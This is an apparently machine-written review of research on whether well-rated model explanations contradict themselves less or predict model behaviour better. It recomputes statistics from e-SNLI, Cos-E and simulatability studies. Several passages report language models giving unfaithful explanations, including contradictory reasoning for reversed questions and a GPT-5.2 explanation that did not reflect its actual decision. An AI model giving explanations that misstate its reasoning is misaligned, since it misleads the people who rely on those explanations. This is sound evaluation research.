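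The template search has a similar weakness. Camburu and colleagues argue that moving an explanation into another label's template should create a contradiction, because the labels exclude each other. This works between entailment and contradiction, but not always between contradiction and neutral. "A dog is not a cat" and "A dog is not necessarily a cat" suggest different labels, but both can be true, because the first implies the second. The team checked whether the hypotheses in 100 pairs were realistic, but this check did not measure how many of the explanations truly conflicted.

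Unrealistic inputs are another source of error. Jang and colleagues read 50 of the new hypotheses for each e-SNLI model, ignoring small grammatical mistakes, judged 81.5% natural on average, and reduced the counts to match. For WT5-base the share was 84%, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way because the sample was small. That uncertainty alone means the adjusted success rate of 12.88% could be anywhere from about 11% to 14%.

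### Longer explanations

Camburu and colleagues suggested replacing the string match with a model trained to recognise contradictions. Natural language inference models can do this. *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models* (2025) applies them to explanations of product recommendations. An inference model takes one statement from the generated explanation and one from a reference, and scores the pair for entailment and contradiction. The same method could check two explanations from one model against each other.

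In that study, the inference models ranked the recommendation systems differently from large language model judges, which compared each statement with the whole reference explanation. The judges' results were also more stable, perhaps partly because a statement taken out of context is easy to misread. Errors also add up when every pair of statements is compared. Two explanations with 20 statements each have 400 pairs, so an inference model that wrongly flagged 1% of them would report about four false contradictions.

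Judges need a definition of a contradiction, and recent definitions are stricter than a string match. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), which assesses long responses from multimodal models, counts two claims as a contradiction only if they concern the same object under the same conditions, they cannot both be true, and the model has not withdrawn either. The stove example would not count under this definition. *AbductionBench* (2026) has a judge mark each reasoning step that a later step contradicts, unless the model acknowledges or resolves the conflict. Both papers look for contradictions within a single response, but their definitions would also work across two responses.

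Even with a better way of recognising contradictions, researchers still need questions that produce them. *Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) generates follow-up questions from the explanation. It extracts simple facts from the original question and the explanation, looks for facts that connect, and writes a yes-or-no question with the answer that the explanation implies. For example, if a model explains that someone donating items to an auction is giving, the follow-up question might be whether donating items implies giving, with "yes" as the implied answer.

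In the best version, 45% of attempts produced a question that could expose a contradiction and had the right expected answer. Another 30% produced no usable output, which is easy to detect. Most of the other attempts produced questions that could not expose a contradiction. The team tested only 20 explanations, all from one model, and evaluated the questions but did not report how often the model contradicted itself. The method also checks the model's later answers rather than its later explanations, so it partly tests whether the model's explanations are consistent with its behaviour.

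Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, generate questions more simply, by reversing a comparison so that answering "yes" to both versions, or "no" to both, is a contradiction. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no, with the explanation that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it again answered no, with the explanation that "south of" means little for places on different continents. String matching would not find this contradiction, because the two explanations apply different standards instead of disagreeing about a fact.

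The team collected ten responses to each question in 4,834 reversed pairs. They counted a pair only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched the model's general tendency to answer "yes" or "no" to similar questions. The share of pairs counted ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini.

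They then used a model judge to classify the reasoning in the pairs they had counted. Across the eight models with at least 30 such pairs, the reasoning used different facts but the same type of argument in a median of 52% of pairs, and a different argument but the same facts in a median of 18%. These shares are approximate, because agreement on the detailed categories was only moderate. The method starts from incompatible answers, so it misses contradictory explanations of answers that are both correct, as in the dog and Husky example.

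Yeh, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE*, search for contradictions in explanations of images. In one example, changing "wearing" to "using" in "Why is the woman wearing goggles?" changed the model's answer from protecting her eyes to taking photographs. But they measure success by how far the explanations' BLEU and similar scores fall, which doesn't count contradictions. In their other test, they edit the image to remove an object that the explanation mentions but the question and answer do not. A good model should then change its explanation, which could also lower these scores.

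Some apparent contradictions come from the question. When Arcuschin and colleagues improved their filter for ambiguous comparisons, the range of rates fell from 3.2–19.6% to 0.04–13.5%. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, add that a model with no preference between two options may also give conflicting answers. They wrote 175 questions designed to avoid both problems and asked each one 20 times. A judge, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the 20 responses into incompatible positions, and the team calculated the entropy:

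*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

Here *p*ₖ is the share of responses in position *k*. *H* is 0 if all 20 responses agree and about 0.69 if they split evenly between two positions. OpenAI and Anthropic models averaged 0.06. Versions of GPT-4.1 that researchers had fine-tuned on narrow data, such as insecure code, mostly scored much higher.

Graham and colleagues measured contradictions between answers, but their method could also be used on explanations. Repeating each question would show how often a model contradicts itself when the input doesn't change, which neither the template search nor eKnowIA measures.

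## Did higher-rated models contradict themselves less on e-SNLI and Cos-E?

Jang and colleagues searched for contradictions in NILE, CAGE and WT5-base, and had people rate 200 explanations from each model on e-ViL's scale from 0 to 1. Camburu and colleagues had searched only one model, so this seems to be the first study in which ratings can be compared with contradiction rates. WT5-base appears twice in the results because the team trained it on both datasets.

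| | Human rating | Success rate | Hit rate | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI: NILE | 0.80 | 3.13% | 2.27% | 90.7% |
| e-SNLI: WT5-base | 0.76 | 12.88% | 1.70% | 90.6% |
| Cos-E: WT5-base | 0.55 | 0.95% | 0.12% | 65.1% |
| Cos-E: CAGE | 0.43 | 0.42% | 0.06% | 61.4% |

The higher-rated model contradicted itself less only on e-SNLI, and only when measured by success rate, the share of test instances with at least one contradiction. NILE, rated higher on that dataset, had about a quarter of WT5-base's success rate. On Cos-E, WT5-base was rated higher than CAGE, but its success rate was more than twice as high. The higher-rated model also had the higher hit rate, the share of proposed contradictory statements that the model produced, on both datasets.

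Jang and colleagues conclude only that better explanations do not necessarily mean fewer contradictions, and they give the Cos-E success rates as their example. One model with clearly higher ratings but clearly more contradictions than another would be enough to support this conclusion. They tested for statistical significance only between each model and a modified version of itself, so the comparisons between original models below are rough estimates from the published figures.

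### e-SNLI: a clear gap in contradictions but not in ratings

The search found contradictions for about 1,265 of the 9,824 e-SNLI test instances with WT5-base and about 307 with NILE. Neither chance nor the uncertain adjustment for unnatural hypotheses can explain a gap that large. The adjustment would narrow it only to about 11% for WT5-base and 3.6% for NILE.

But the search also tried many more statements on WT5-base. It proposed about 88,000 contradictory statements for that model, which produced 1,494 of them, or about 1.2 for each affected instance. Jang and colleagues do not give the counts for NILE. If NILE also produced 1.2 statements per affected instance, it produced about 360 in total, and its hit rate of 2.27% implies that the search proposed only about 16,000, or fewer than two per test instance, compared with nine for WT5-base.

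The two measures may disagree because eKnowIA proposed far fewer contradictory statements for NILE than for WT5-base, although NILE was somewhat more likely to produce any given one. WT5-base may have written more explanations of the kinds that eKnowIA's rules can alter. eKnowIA's low success rate against NILE is therefore weak evidence that NILE is the more consistent model.

The ratings are even less certain. Jang and colleagues do not report how much scores varied between explanations, but a standard deviation of 0.3 would be typical. With 200 explanations per model, the standard error of the difference would be 0.03, so a gap of 0.04 could easily be due to chance. If a larger sample of ratings put WT5-base ahead, both results would reverse, and the better-rated model would contradict itself more by success rate but less by hit rate.

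### Cos-E: a clear gap in ratings but not in contradictions

On Cos-E, the gap in ratings is 0.12, which is hard to attribute to chance. The gap would be about 2.4 standard errors even if every explanation had scored 0 or 1, the case in which scores vary most. WT5-base also answered correctly more often than CAGE, which may have raised its rating if the sample included explanations of wrong answers. But the difference in accuracy is 3.7 points, so it could account for at most about 0.04 of the gap.

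The evidence on contradictions is weak because the counts are small. The Cos-E test set has 950 questions, so the example that Jang and colleagues use compares contradictions on nine questions with contradictions on four.

A simple test is to suppose that the two models are equally prone to contradiction, so that each of the 13 affected questions is equally likely to belong to either. There are 2¹³, or 8,192, ways to divide 13 questions between two models. One particular model gets nine or more of them in 715 + 286 + 78 + 13 + 1 = 1,093 ways, and either model could be the one that does, so

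*p* = 2 × 1,093 / 8,192 ≈ 0.27

A split at least this uneven would occur about 27% of the time by chance. The test treats the 13 questions as separate, but both models answered the same 950 questions and may have contradicted themselves on some of the same ones. Overlap would lower the 27%, but only to 6% even if all four of CAGE's questions were among WT5-base's nine. The data are compatible with WT5-base contradicting itself from 0.6 to 10 times as often as CAGE.

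Some of the counted pairs are also doubtful. Two of CAGE's four, the ones about the stove and about hope, are not real contradictions. Without them, CAGE would have two contradictions to WT5-base's nine, with a *p* of about 0.07, provided that all nine are genuine. That would be stronger evidence of a difference, but the result depends heavily on a few judgements about odd sentences.

The hit rates don't add much. WT5-base's 0.12% comes from 13 statements, and CAGE's 0.06% probably comes from about four.

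Neither dataset has a clear counterexample to the idea that better explanations mean fewer contradictions. On e-SNLI, the models clearly differ in how often they contradict themselves, but their explanations may not differ in quality. Quality does clearly differ on Cos-E, but the rate of contradictions may not. The uncertainty about quality on e-SNLI would also weaken any argument that cites the success rates there as evidence that better explanations mean fewer contradictions.

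### What two pairs of models can tell us

Even if both rankings were certain on both datasets, we could conclude very little about models in general from two pairs. If quality and consistency were unrelated, the better-rated model would have fewer contradictions in both pairs a quarter of the time, as often as two coin tosses both come up heads.

The models also differ in ways that could affect contradictions. WT5-base answers first and then explains, while CAGE explains first. NILE writes a candidate explanation for every label, so its candidates often include opposite claims, but a reader sees both claims only if the classifier picks different labels for two related hypotheses. In two of the four published examples, NILE contradicted itself even though its label stayed the same. For example, it explained one "entailment" with "A young boy is a small boy" and another with "A young boy is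 a small female".

Accuracy could confound the comparison on Cos-E but not on e-SNLI, where the two models were almost equally accurate. The e-SNLI comparison would therefore be the better one, but the models' ratings there are so close that it is less informative.

Comparing WT5-base's results across the two datasets is a poor test of whether better explanations come with fewer contradictions, because the search for contradictions could change less of the input on Cos-E. On e-SNLI it could write a completely new hypothesis, whereas on Cos-E it could change only the two wrong answers. The question and the right answer stayed the same, so the model's explanation was less likely to change. The search therefore succeeded less often on Cos-E than on e-SNLI (0.95% and 12.88%), even though the model's explanations were rated much lower there (0.55 and 0.76). The number of attempts does not explain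 the difference, because the search proposed about 12 statements per question on Cos-E and nine per instance on e-SNLI.

A more direct test would be whether a single model contradicts its poorly rated explanations more often than its highly rated ones. Jang and colleagues do not report this, and their data would allow only a rough test. If 12.88% of WT5-base's 200 rated e-SNLI explanations led to a contradiction, that would be about 26 explanations. Comparing their ratings with those of the other 174 would reliably detect a difference of about 0.18 or more, but could easily miss a smaller one. On Cos-E, only about two rated explanations would have led to a contradiction.

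### Why a well-rated model can contradict itself

The measurements leave the question open, but there are good reasons to expect ratings and contradictions to come apart.

A model could in principle get a perfect rating on its test set and still contradict every one of those explanations on other inputs. In the e-ViL procedure, raters aren't asked to compare an explanation with what the model wrote about the same premise and a different hypothesis. Ratings also normally cover ordinary test inputs, while the search generates new inputs that are likely to produce contradictions. For example, a rater might have seen "A dirt bike is a motorbike" and given it a perfect rating. The contradicting explanation, "A dirt bike is not a motorbike", would not have been in an ordinary sample because the search generated the hypothesis that led to it.

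Reviewing answers together can reveal things that reviewing them one at a time does not. In *Batch-of-Thought*, Yang, Jia and colleagues (2026) had one language model answer four or eight questions with reasons, and a second model review the whole batch, partly to find answers that seem plausible alone but conflict with the others. With GPT-4o, average accuracy across six datasets was 2.6 points higher than when each answer was reviewed separately. Some of the gain may have come from reusing good reasoning between questions rather than from noticing conflicts. On mathematics questions, accuracy fell from 86.5% to 85.3%.

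Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, measured the difference between single and joint scores more directly, although for answers and not explanations. They wrote 390 sets of facts, each with five to eight related questions. For every question, a model had to say whether the facts entail a statement, contradict it, or leave it open. A logic solver then checked whether all the model's answers to a set could be true together. When the researchers had the model repair the conflicts the solver found, the share of consistent sets rose from 0.56 to 0.94, while accuracy on individual questions changed only slightly. Consistency can rise without accuracy because a model can remove a conflict by giving up a right answer instead of a wrong one.

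### How much can contradictions lower the average rating?

Suppose raters did score both explanations in every pair. A short calculation shows how high the average could still be.

Take *N* test inputs and pair the model's explanation for each with its explanation for one new input about the same context. A share *r* of the pairs are contradictory. In each contradictory pair, one explanation scores 0 and the other scores 1, and every explanation in the remaining pairs scores 1. There are 2*N* explanations and *rN* of them score 0, so

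average quality = (2*N* − *rN*) / 2*N* = 1 − *r*/2

For WT5-base on e-SNLI, *r* is about 0.129 and the upper limit on the average is 0.94. For NILE, *r* is 0.031 and the limit is 0.98. A fourfold difference in detected contradictions changes the limit by only 0.05. If the standard deviation is 0.3, a rating based on 200 explanations has a margin of error of about 0.04, so a difference of 0.05 would be hard to see even if the models were otherwise equally good.

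WT5-base was rated 0.76, far below its limit, so other faults must account for most of its lost marks. Even if the original explanation were the false one in every contradictory pair, the worst case for an ordinary sample, the detected contradictions would lower the average by only 0.13.

The calculation makes three assumptions:

- **Raters give a false explanation 0.** This seems reasonable for many of the contradictions on e-SNLI, because Jang and colleagues observe that they usually conflict with common sense. One of WT5-base's explanations was "A water buffalo is a plant." If raters gave such explanations partial credit, the limit would be higher.
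- **No explanation belongs to more than one pair.** A single false explanation could contradict several true ones but would lose marks only once, so sharing can also raise the limit.
- **Everything else is perfect.** This is unrealistic, but it is what makes the result an upper limit. Real models make other mistakes, and sometimes both explanations in a pair are bad.

Sometimes a rater would accept both explanations. Zhao and Daumé, in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, give an example in which GPT-4 explained why a hotel review was truthful and also why the same review was deceptive, citing the review's positive language both times. Each explanation is plausible alone, and the review may really be full of positive language, so a rater who saw only one would have little reason to give it a low rating. eKnowIA would not count this as a contradiction, because neither explanation denies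 a statement in the other. But they can't both be good reasons for their answers, and if every pair were like this one, the average rating could still be close to 1.

If raters never gave full marks to a false explanation, a model that got full marks on every possible input, including any that a search might generate, would never contradict itself. All its explanations about a given context would be true, and true statements about the same context cannot contradict each other. A perfect score on a test set is a much weaker result, because it covers only the questions in that set. The argument also fails if raters can be fooled, which is more likely when an explanation concerns something they can't check.

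### Poor explanations with few contradictions

A model can also get low ratings for its explanations and still rarely contradict itself. For example, a model that explained every answer with "because it is raining" would get very low ratings but never contradict itself. Real models don't go that far, but vague explanations have a similar effect because they make fewer specific claims that could conflict.

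In Salla and colleagues' scheme, the answer "unknown" commits a model to nothing, so a model could be perfectly consistent by always giving it. To rule this out in their results, they checked how often the models answered "unknown". It made up between 17% and 19% of answers with and without the repairs.

An explanation's length is one sign of how much there is to contradict. Villa and colleagues found that their method produced better follow-up questions from longer explanations. With the two best versions, question quality was 0.5 to 0.6 points higher for each additional sentence, on a scale from 0 to 4. Their longest explanations had only four sentences, so the trend may not continue. Still, a model that writes fuller explanations, which people may well prefer, could have more detected contradictions just because it makes more claims.

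Something like this might have happened with CAGE. Raters answered "no" or "weak no" 54% of the time for CAGE's explanations, compared with 45% for WT5-base's. If each of CAGE's four affected questions yielded one contradictory statement, its hit rate implies that the search proposed roughly 7,000 statements, compared with 11,000 for WT5-base. CAGE may have had fewer contradictions partly because the search generated fewer statements from its explanations.

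### Has anyone repeated the comparison with newer models?

NILE, CAGE and WT5-base date from 2019 and 2020. They are very small by current standards, and each learned to explain by imitating the explanations in one dataset. No published study seems to both collect human ratings and search for contradictory explanations in the same set of models from 2025 or 2026, though several studies do part of this.

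The closest study is by Arcuschin and colleagues, who asked 15 recent models pairs of reversed comparison questions. They stress that each chain of reasoning can look coherent alone even when the two contradict each other. They also found that the rate of contradictory pairs didn't depend only on accuracy. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about as accurate on the questions as the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its rate was 1.84%, compared with 0.45% for the older model. However, nobody rated the quality of the reasoning, so the study can't show whether models with better-looking reasoning had fewer contradictory pairs. It also concerns reasoning that comes before the answer, which may behave differently from a short explanation.

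Zhao and Daumé tested Llama-2, Mistral and Yi-1.5 on deciding whether hotel and product reviews were genuine. Their score compares how strongly a model favours its own answer over the opposite one with and without the explanation:

score = log-odds of the answer given the review and explanation − log-odds given the review alone

By this measure, between 62% and 86% of explanations were inconsistent with the answer they accompanied. The figure may be too high, because the researchers had fine-tuned the models to answer from the review alone, and adding an explanation changes the format of the prompt. That change could make a model less confident even if the explanation supports its answer. The study also measures whether explanations are consistent with the answer, not with each other, and has no human ratings of quality.

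In their 2025 study, Yeh and colleagues attacked systems built on DistilGPT2, a small and much older language model, and used text-similarity metrics instead of human ratings. Villa and colleagues state that they did not analyse the quality of the explanations they questioned.

Large models probably make fewer mistakes like "A water buffalo is a plant", so the old contradiction rates are a poor guide to current ones. It is harder to guess whether the relationship between ratings and contradictions has changed. If nearly all explanations now read well, ratings may predict contradictions less well because they vary less.

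### A better test

A convincing test would need many more models. Researchers would need about 29 for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between ratings and contradiction rates, or about 14 for a correlation of 0.7. They would need more if some were versions of the same model, because those are likely to behave similarly. Including some versions would still help, because comparing models with the same architecture removes one of the main confounders in the 2023 study.

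Each model would also need more data. An 80% chance, as before, of distinguishing ratings of 0.80 and 0.76 requires about 900 explanations per model if the standard deviation is 0.3. The same chance of distinguishing success rates of 0.95% and 0.42% requires about 3,800 questions, four times as many as Jang and colleagues had for Cos-E. The questions would also need to be hard enough, or the rating scale fine enough, for good models to get different scores, because a correlation is hard to find when one measure barely varies.

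The search should give every model the same number of chances to contradict itself. One way is to pool the new questions written for each model and ask every model all of them. Explanations would still differ in length, so the analysis should adjust for length and for the number of distinct claims in each explanation. It should also adjust for accuracy, because a more accurate model may have better ratings and fewer contradictions even if its explanations aren't the cause.

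Current models write longer explanations, so a model judge should replace string matching, and people should check samples of both the pairs it flags and the pairs it passes. The model being tested should answer each question several times, to separate contradictions that depend on the question from random variation. Arcuschin and colleagues collected 10 responses per question. When they collected 100 for the eight models with the lowest contradiction rates, an average of 76% of the contradictory pairs still met their criteria, so 10 responses leave some noise.

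Finally, people should rate explanations for both the ordinary questions and the new ones, including explanations that accompany wrong answers, without knowing which questions are new. If ratings on ordinary questions fail to predict contradictions, this would show whether raters accept bad explanations or the bad explanations appear only on questions that nobody normally asks. The 2023 data can't separate these possibilities. In the first case, the rating procedure needs to improve, perhaps by showing raters two explanations at once. In the second, the procedure may be fine, and the test set needs harder questions.

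## Do higher-rated explanations from large language models predict what the models do?

An explanation is consistent with a model's behaviour if it leads readers to correctly predict the model's answers to other questions. To test this, the model must answer another question but need not explain its answer. The test therefore suits large language models, whose explanations are too long and varied for a search that relies on matching text.

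The most direct evidence comes from comparing several explanations of the same question, because the question's difficulty is then the same for each. Comparing whole models would tell someone choosing between them more, but models that explain better are often also larger, which makes the results harder to interpret.

### Predicting answers to new questions

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) measures *counterfactual simulatability*, which is how well an explanation lets people infer the model's answers to related questions. This is a different team from the one that developed REV. In the paper's main example, GPT-4 answered yes to "Is it hard to get a BLT in Casablanca?" Its explanation was coherent and gave correct background facts: Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't often eat pork, and a BLT contains bacon. A reader would expect another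 yes to "Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?", but GPT-4 answered no.

The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write new questions that the explanation should help a reader to predict.
3. Annotators infer from the explanation how the model would answer each new question. If the explanation doesn't imply an answer, they mark the question as unsimulatable and it drops out.
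4. The model answers the remaining questions.

The score is called precision:

precision = (1 / |C*|) × Σ 1[*h*(*x′*) = *o*(*x′*)]

Here C* is the set of simulatable questions, *h*(*x′*) is the answer the annotator inferred for question *x′*, and *o*(*x′*) is the model's actual answer. The bracket is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. If the annotator can infer answers to six new questions and the model answers five of them as expected, precision is 5/6, or 83%.

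Annotators may use common sense to fill gaps in the explanation. For example, "Omnivores can use chopsticks" implies yes to "Can pigs use chopsticks?", because pigs are omnivores. But it isn't always clear which questions an explanation covers. One model compared average lifespans to explain why a monkey would not outlive a human, and annotators disagreed about whether this implied an answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?" On StrategyQA, the set of yes-or-no questions that RORA's developers also used, the kappa for agreement between annotators was 0.50.

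Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, having each model explain either before or after it answered. Average precision on StrategyQA ranged from 76.8% to 83.9%, compared with about 50% for guessing. GPT-4's explanations were 5.5 points more precise than GPT-3.5's. The order of explanation and answer changed precision by only about one point.

### Precision and plausibility

The team also had people rate how plausible each explanation was, based on its factual correctness and logical coherence. Each question had four explanations, one from each combination of model and order. The researchers correlated plausibility with precision across the four, then averaged the results over all the questions. The average Pearson correlation was 0.012 and the average Spearman correlation was 0.021. By this measure, the ratings were almost useless for identifying which explanation best predicted a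 model's other answers.

Chen and colleagues argue that noise can't explain this result, because different annotators' plausibility ratings correlated at about 0.38 with each other. But that figure concerns only the noise in the ratings. Precision is noisy too. The team generated ten new questions per explanation for StrategyQA, and about 59% were simulatable, so a typical precision score probably depends on about six questions. If an explanation's true precision is 80%, the standard error with six questions is

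√(0.8 × 0.2 / 6) ≈ 0.16

Average precision differed by only 7 points across the four combinations, so chance could account for much of the difference between two explanations of the same question.

A standard approximation shows how much this matters:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of precision)

The reliability of a measure is the correlation between two independent attempts at it. It is about 0.38 for a single annotator's ratings. Suppose it is only 0.2 for precision. The expected observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, which is about 0.28. A true correlation of 0.5 would therefore appear as 0.14, and one of 0.1 would appear as 0.03. Having only four explanations per question adds noise. If ratings and precision were unrelated, the Spearman correlation for a single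 question would have a standard deviation of 0.58, and the average over 100 questions would still have a standard error of about 0.06. A strong relationship should therefore still have been visible, but a weak one could easily have been missed.

The researchers also ran a control to check that precision could detect bad explanations. They took StrategyQA questions that a model had answered correctly and made it defend the answer it had not chosen. Precision was 38.2% for these forced explanations, compared with 83.4% for the normal ones. A score below 50% makes sense because the model still answered new questions according to its original conclusion.

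This control also suggests that the near-zero correlation may not extend to bad explanations. It was measured only on explanations that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote for their own answers, and most of those explanations were reasonably good. The forced explanations defended wrong answers, so raters would presumably have found many of them implausible, and including them would probably have made the correlation clearly positive. Ratings might still help to reject a terrible explanation, even if they can't identify the best of four decent ones. Both models also date from 2023 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated the measurement on current models.

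*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) reported a similar result from an earlier experiment with different kinds of explanation. People predicted classifiers' answers with and without explanations, and also rated the explanations. The ratings did not predict how much the explanations helped. Most of the explanations came from methods such as LIME, which estimates how much each part of the input influenced the answer, so the finding may not fully apply to free-text explanations.

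### Which explanations help?

Precision can overstate what readers learn from an explanation, because they might have predicted the same answers without it. This problem is clearest when the model writes longer texts. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to news summaries and medical suggestions. No reader could predict the exact wording of a summary, so the researchers split each explanation into small units, such as "include the key event", and checked how many the model followed in its next output.

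For GPT-4 Turbo, precision on news summaries was 0.81 when the explanation came before the output and 0.89 when it came after. On medical suggestions, it was 0.51 and 0.59. Most readers would expect a summary to include the key event even without an explanation, so the high scores for summaries may have little to do with the explanations. The low medical scores are also uncertain, because GPT-4 Turbo split only 57% of the medical explanations correctly, compared with 96% for news. When the researchers gave the model its earlier explanation while it wrote the new output, precision rose to 1.00, so the scoring could at least detect an output that followed the explanation.

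Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, deal with the problem by measuring how much the explanation improves a predictor's accuracy, as older tests of simulatability do, but on new questions. They divide this gain by the largest improvement possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 78%, the normalized gain is 0.08 / 0.30, or 27%.

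The researchers tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Most questions described a real case from a public dataset, such as a patient who might have heart disease, and the new question described another case that differed in at most two features. Five other language models acted as predictors. On average, every model's explanations raised the predictors' accuracy, with gains ranging from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalized gain of 11.0% to 36.5%.

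The average doesn't show how badly some explanations failed. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve.

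Nobody rated these explanations for quality, but Mayne and colleagues did test replacing each one with an explanation from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. With these substitutes, the normalized gain ranged from 28.0% to 33.2% across the five families, compared with 30.2% to 35.9% for the models' own explanations. The substitutes therefore provided roughly 90% of the benefit. Most of what helped the predictors must have been information that any competent explanation would contain, such as which symptoms matter for a diagnosis.

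This gives some reason to expect a loose connection between quality and prediction. A garbled or irrelevant explanation could not provide that information, and a rater would mark it down. But the remaining benefit comes from something particular to the model, and a rater who knows nothing about the model can't judge whether the explanation captures it. Ratings could therefore separate bad explanations from decent ones but fail to rank the decent ones, as the results of Chen and colleagues would suggest.

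The form of an explanation can matter more than how polished it is. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) used 1,204 pairs of questions, with both questions in a pair about the same Wikipedia passage, and had GPT-5 mini predict three models' answers to the second question. They compared the models' own explanations with statements about which text had most influenced the answer. They identified that text by altering parts of the passage. The table shows how many percentage points each type of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

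| | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Short explanation after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Most influential sentence, quoted in a fixed template | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Influential text, rewritten by GPT-4o mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

Quoting a sentence in a stiff template helped much more than having GPT-4o mini rewrite the influential text as fluent prose. Human raters might well prefer the fluent version, because grammar had the strongest correlation with whether people found an explanation acceptable in Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues' study of GPT-3's explanations. However, Hong and Roth did not collect ratings. GPT-4o mini also had to produce a single concise sentence, so the rewriting may have removed useful detail as well as making the text more fluent.

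Step-by-step reasoning helped most. One question was about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, but the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine. The predictor first guessed a date. After reading reasoning that mentioned the mismatch, it correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer. Much of the information in the reasoning is about the passage rather than the model. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points when GPT-5 mini predicted Llama's answers, and an average of 18.2 points when it predicted the other two models' answers.

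Chen and colleagues had found almost no difference between reasoning before the answer and explaining afterwards. The two results are compatible because precision covers only questions for which the explanation implies an answer, so an explanation that helps with twice as many questions doesn't score higher for it. The gain in accuracy covers every question, so long reasoning can score higher by touching on more of the passage.

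### Are models with better explanations more faithful?

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, found that larger models give explanations that are more faithful and more similar to human explanations. They studied a different kind of explanation, in which the model makes a small edit to the input that should change its answer. For example, a model that classifies a film review as negative might replace "dull" with "engaging". They tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on film reviews and e-SNLI.

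They measured faithfulness by the flip rate, which is how often the edit really changes the model's answer. They measured similarity to human explanations by the share of edits that fell on words human annotators had highlighted as evidence. Model size had a Spearman correlation of 0.87 with the flip rate and 0.78 with that share. The flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

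Size alone could produce most of the association between the two. If they had no connection except through size, one would still expect them to correlate at about 0.87 × 0.78, or 0.68. The published results for individual models allow a rough check. On e-SNLI, with the plainest prompt, the flip rate and the overlap have a Spearman correlation of 0.76 across the ten models. Size correlates at 0.90 with the flip rate and 0.77 with the overlap, so the correlation with size held constant is

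(0.76 − 0.90 × 0.77) / √((1 − 0.90²) × (1 − 0.77²)) ≈ 0.2

With ten models, this is indistinguishable from zero.

The researchers also varied the prompt, which makes it possible to compare the same models with themselves. In one version, the model made its edit in the same conversation as its original answer. In another, it first listed the words that had caused its answer and then edited only those. These are the averages over all ten models and both tasks:

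| | Flip rate | Overlap with human evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 62% | 0.40 |
| Same conversation | 65% | 0.43 |
| List the important words first | 63% | 0.46 |

Asking models to list the important words first produced the most human-like edits but hardly changed the flip rate. Kalyvas and colleagues say this prompt lowers faithfulness, which is true compared with the same-conversation prompt, but on average it did slightly better than the plain prompt. An instruction can make explanations look more human without making them much more faithful, and model size can't explain this result.

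The flip rate also partly measures skill at editing. With the plain prompt, the smallest Llama model's edits changed its own answer on only 3% of film reviews. The model may have been unable to rewrite a review convincingly, regardless of how good its explanations would have been in ordinary prose. Overlap with highlighted words is also only a proxy for quality, since nobody rated the edits.

Size may matter less among stronger models. Mayne and colleagues found that the normalized gain rose steadily with size in the Qwen 3 family and tended to rise in the Gemma 3 family, but they found no clear trend among the proprietary models. If an association between quality and faithfulness depends on including very small models, it might therefore disappear among the models people use most.

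### Compressing a model without changing its size

Quantization is another way to separate quality from size, because it compresses a model without changing its number of parameters. Wang and colleagues used two tests of faithfulness to study explanations from quantized models. In the first, they added prompt examples that favoured a particular answer, and marked an explanation as unfaithful if it didn't reflect this bias. The second was CC-SHAP, which Parcalabescu and Frank introduced in 2024. It estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. Scores range from −1 to 1, and a score of 1 means that the patterns match. If "BLT" and "Casablanca" mattered most for both GPT-4's answer and its explanation, the score would be high.

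On average, compression lowered both quality and faithfulness. Automatic quality scores fell by up to 4.4%, faithfulness by up to 3.9% and human ratings by up to 8.5%. But damage to the model could affect quality and faithfulness separately, so these drops don't show that one predicts the other.

Some cases go against the average. When the researchers compressed the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with AWQ, people's trust in its e-SNLI explanations fell sharply, but its results on two tests of faithfulness hardly changed. The share of explanations that passed the bias test went from 93.0% to 92.6%, and the CC-SHAP score went from 0.835 to 0.840. People evidently noticed a decline in the explanations that neither test detected.

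Size doesn't even guarantee that quality and faithfulness rise together. These are the e-SNLI results for the uncompressed Qwen2.5 models:

| Parameters | TIGERScore | Passed the bias test | CC-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | −0.13 | 90.2% | 0.843 |
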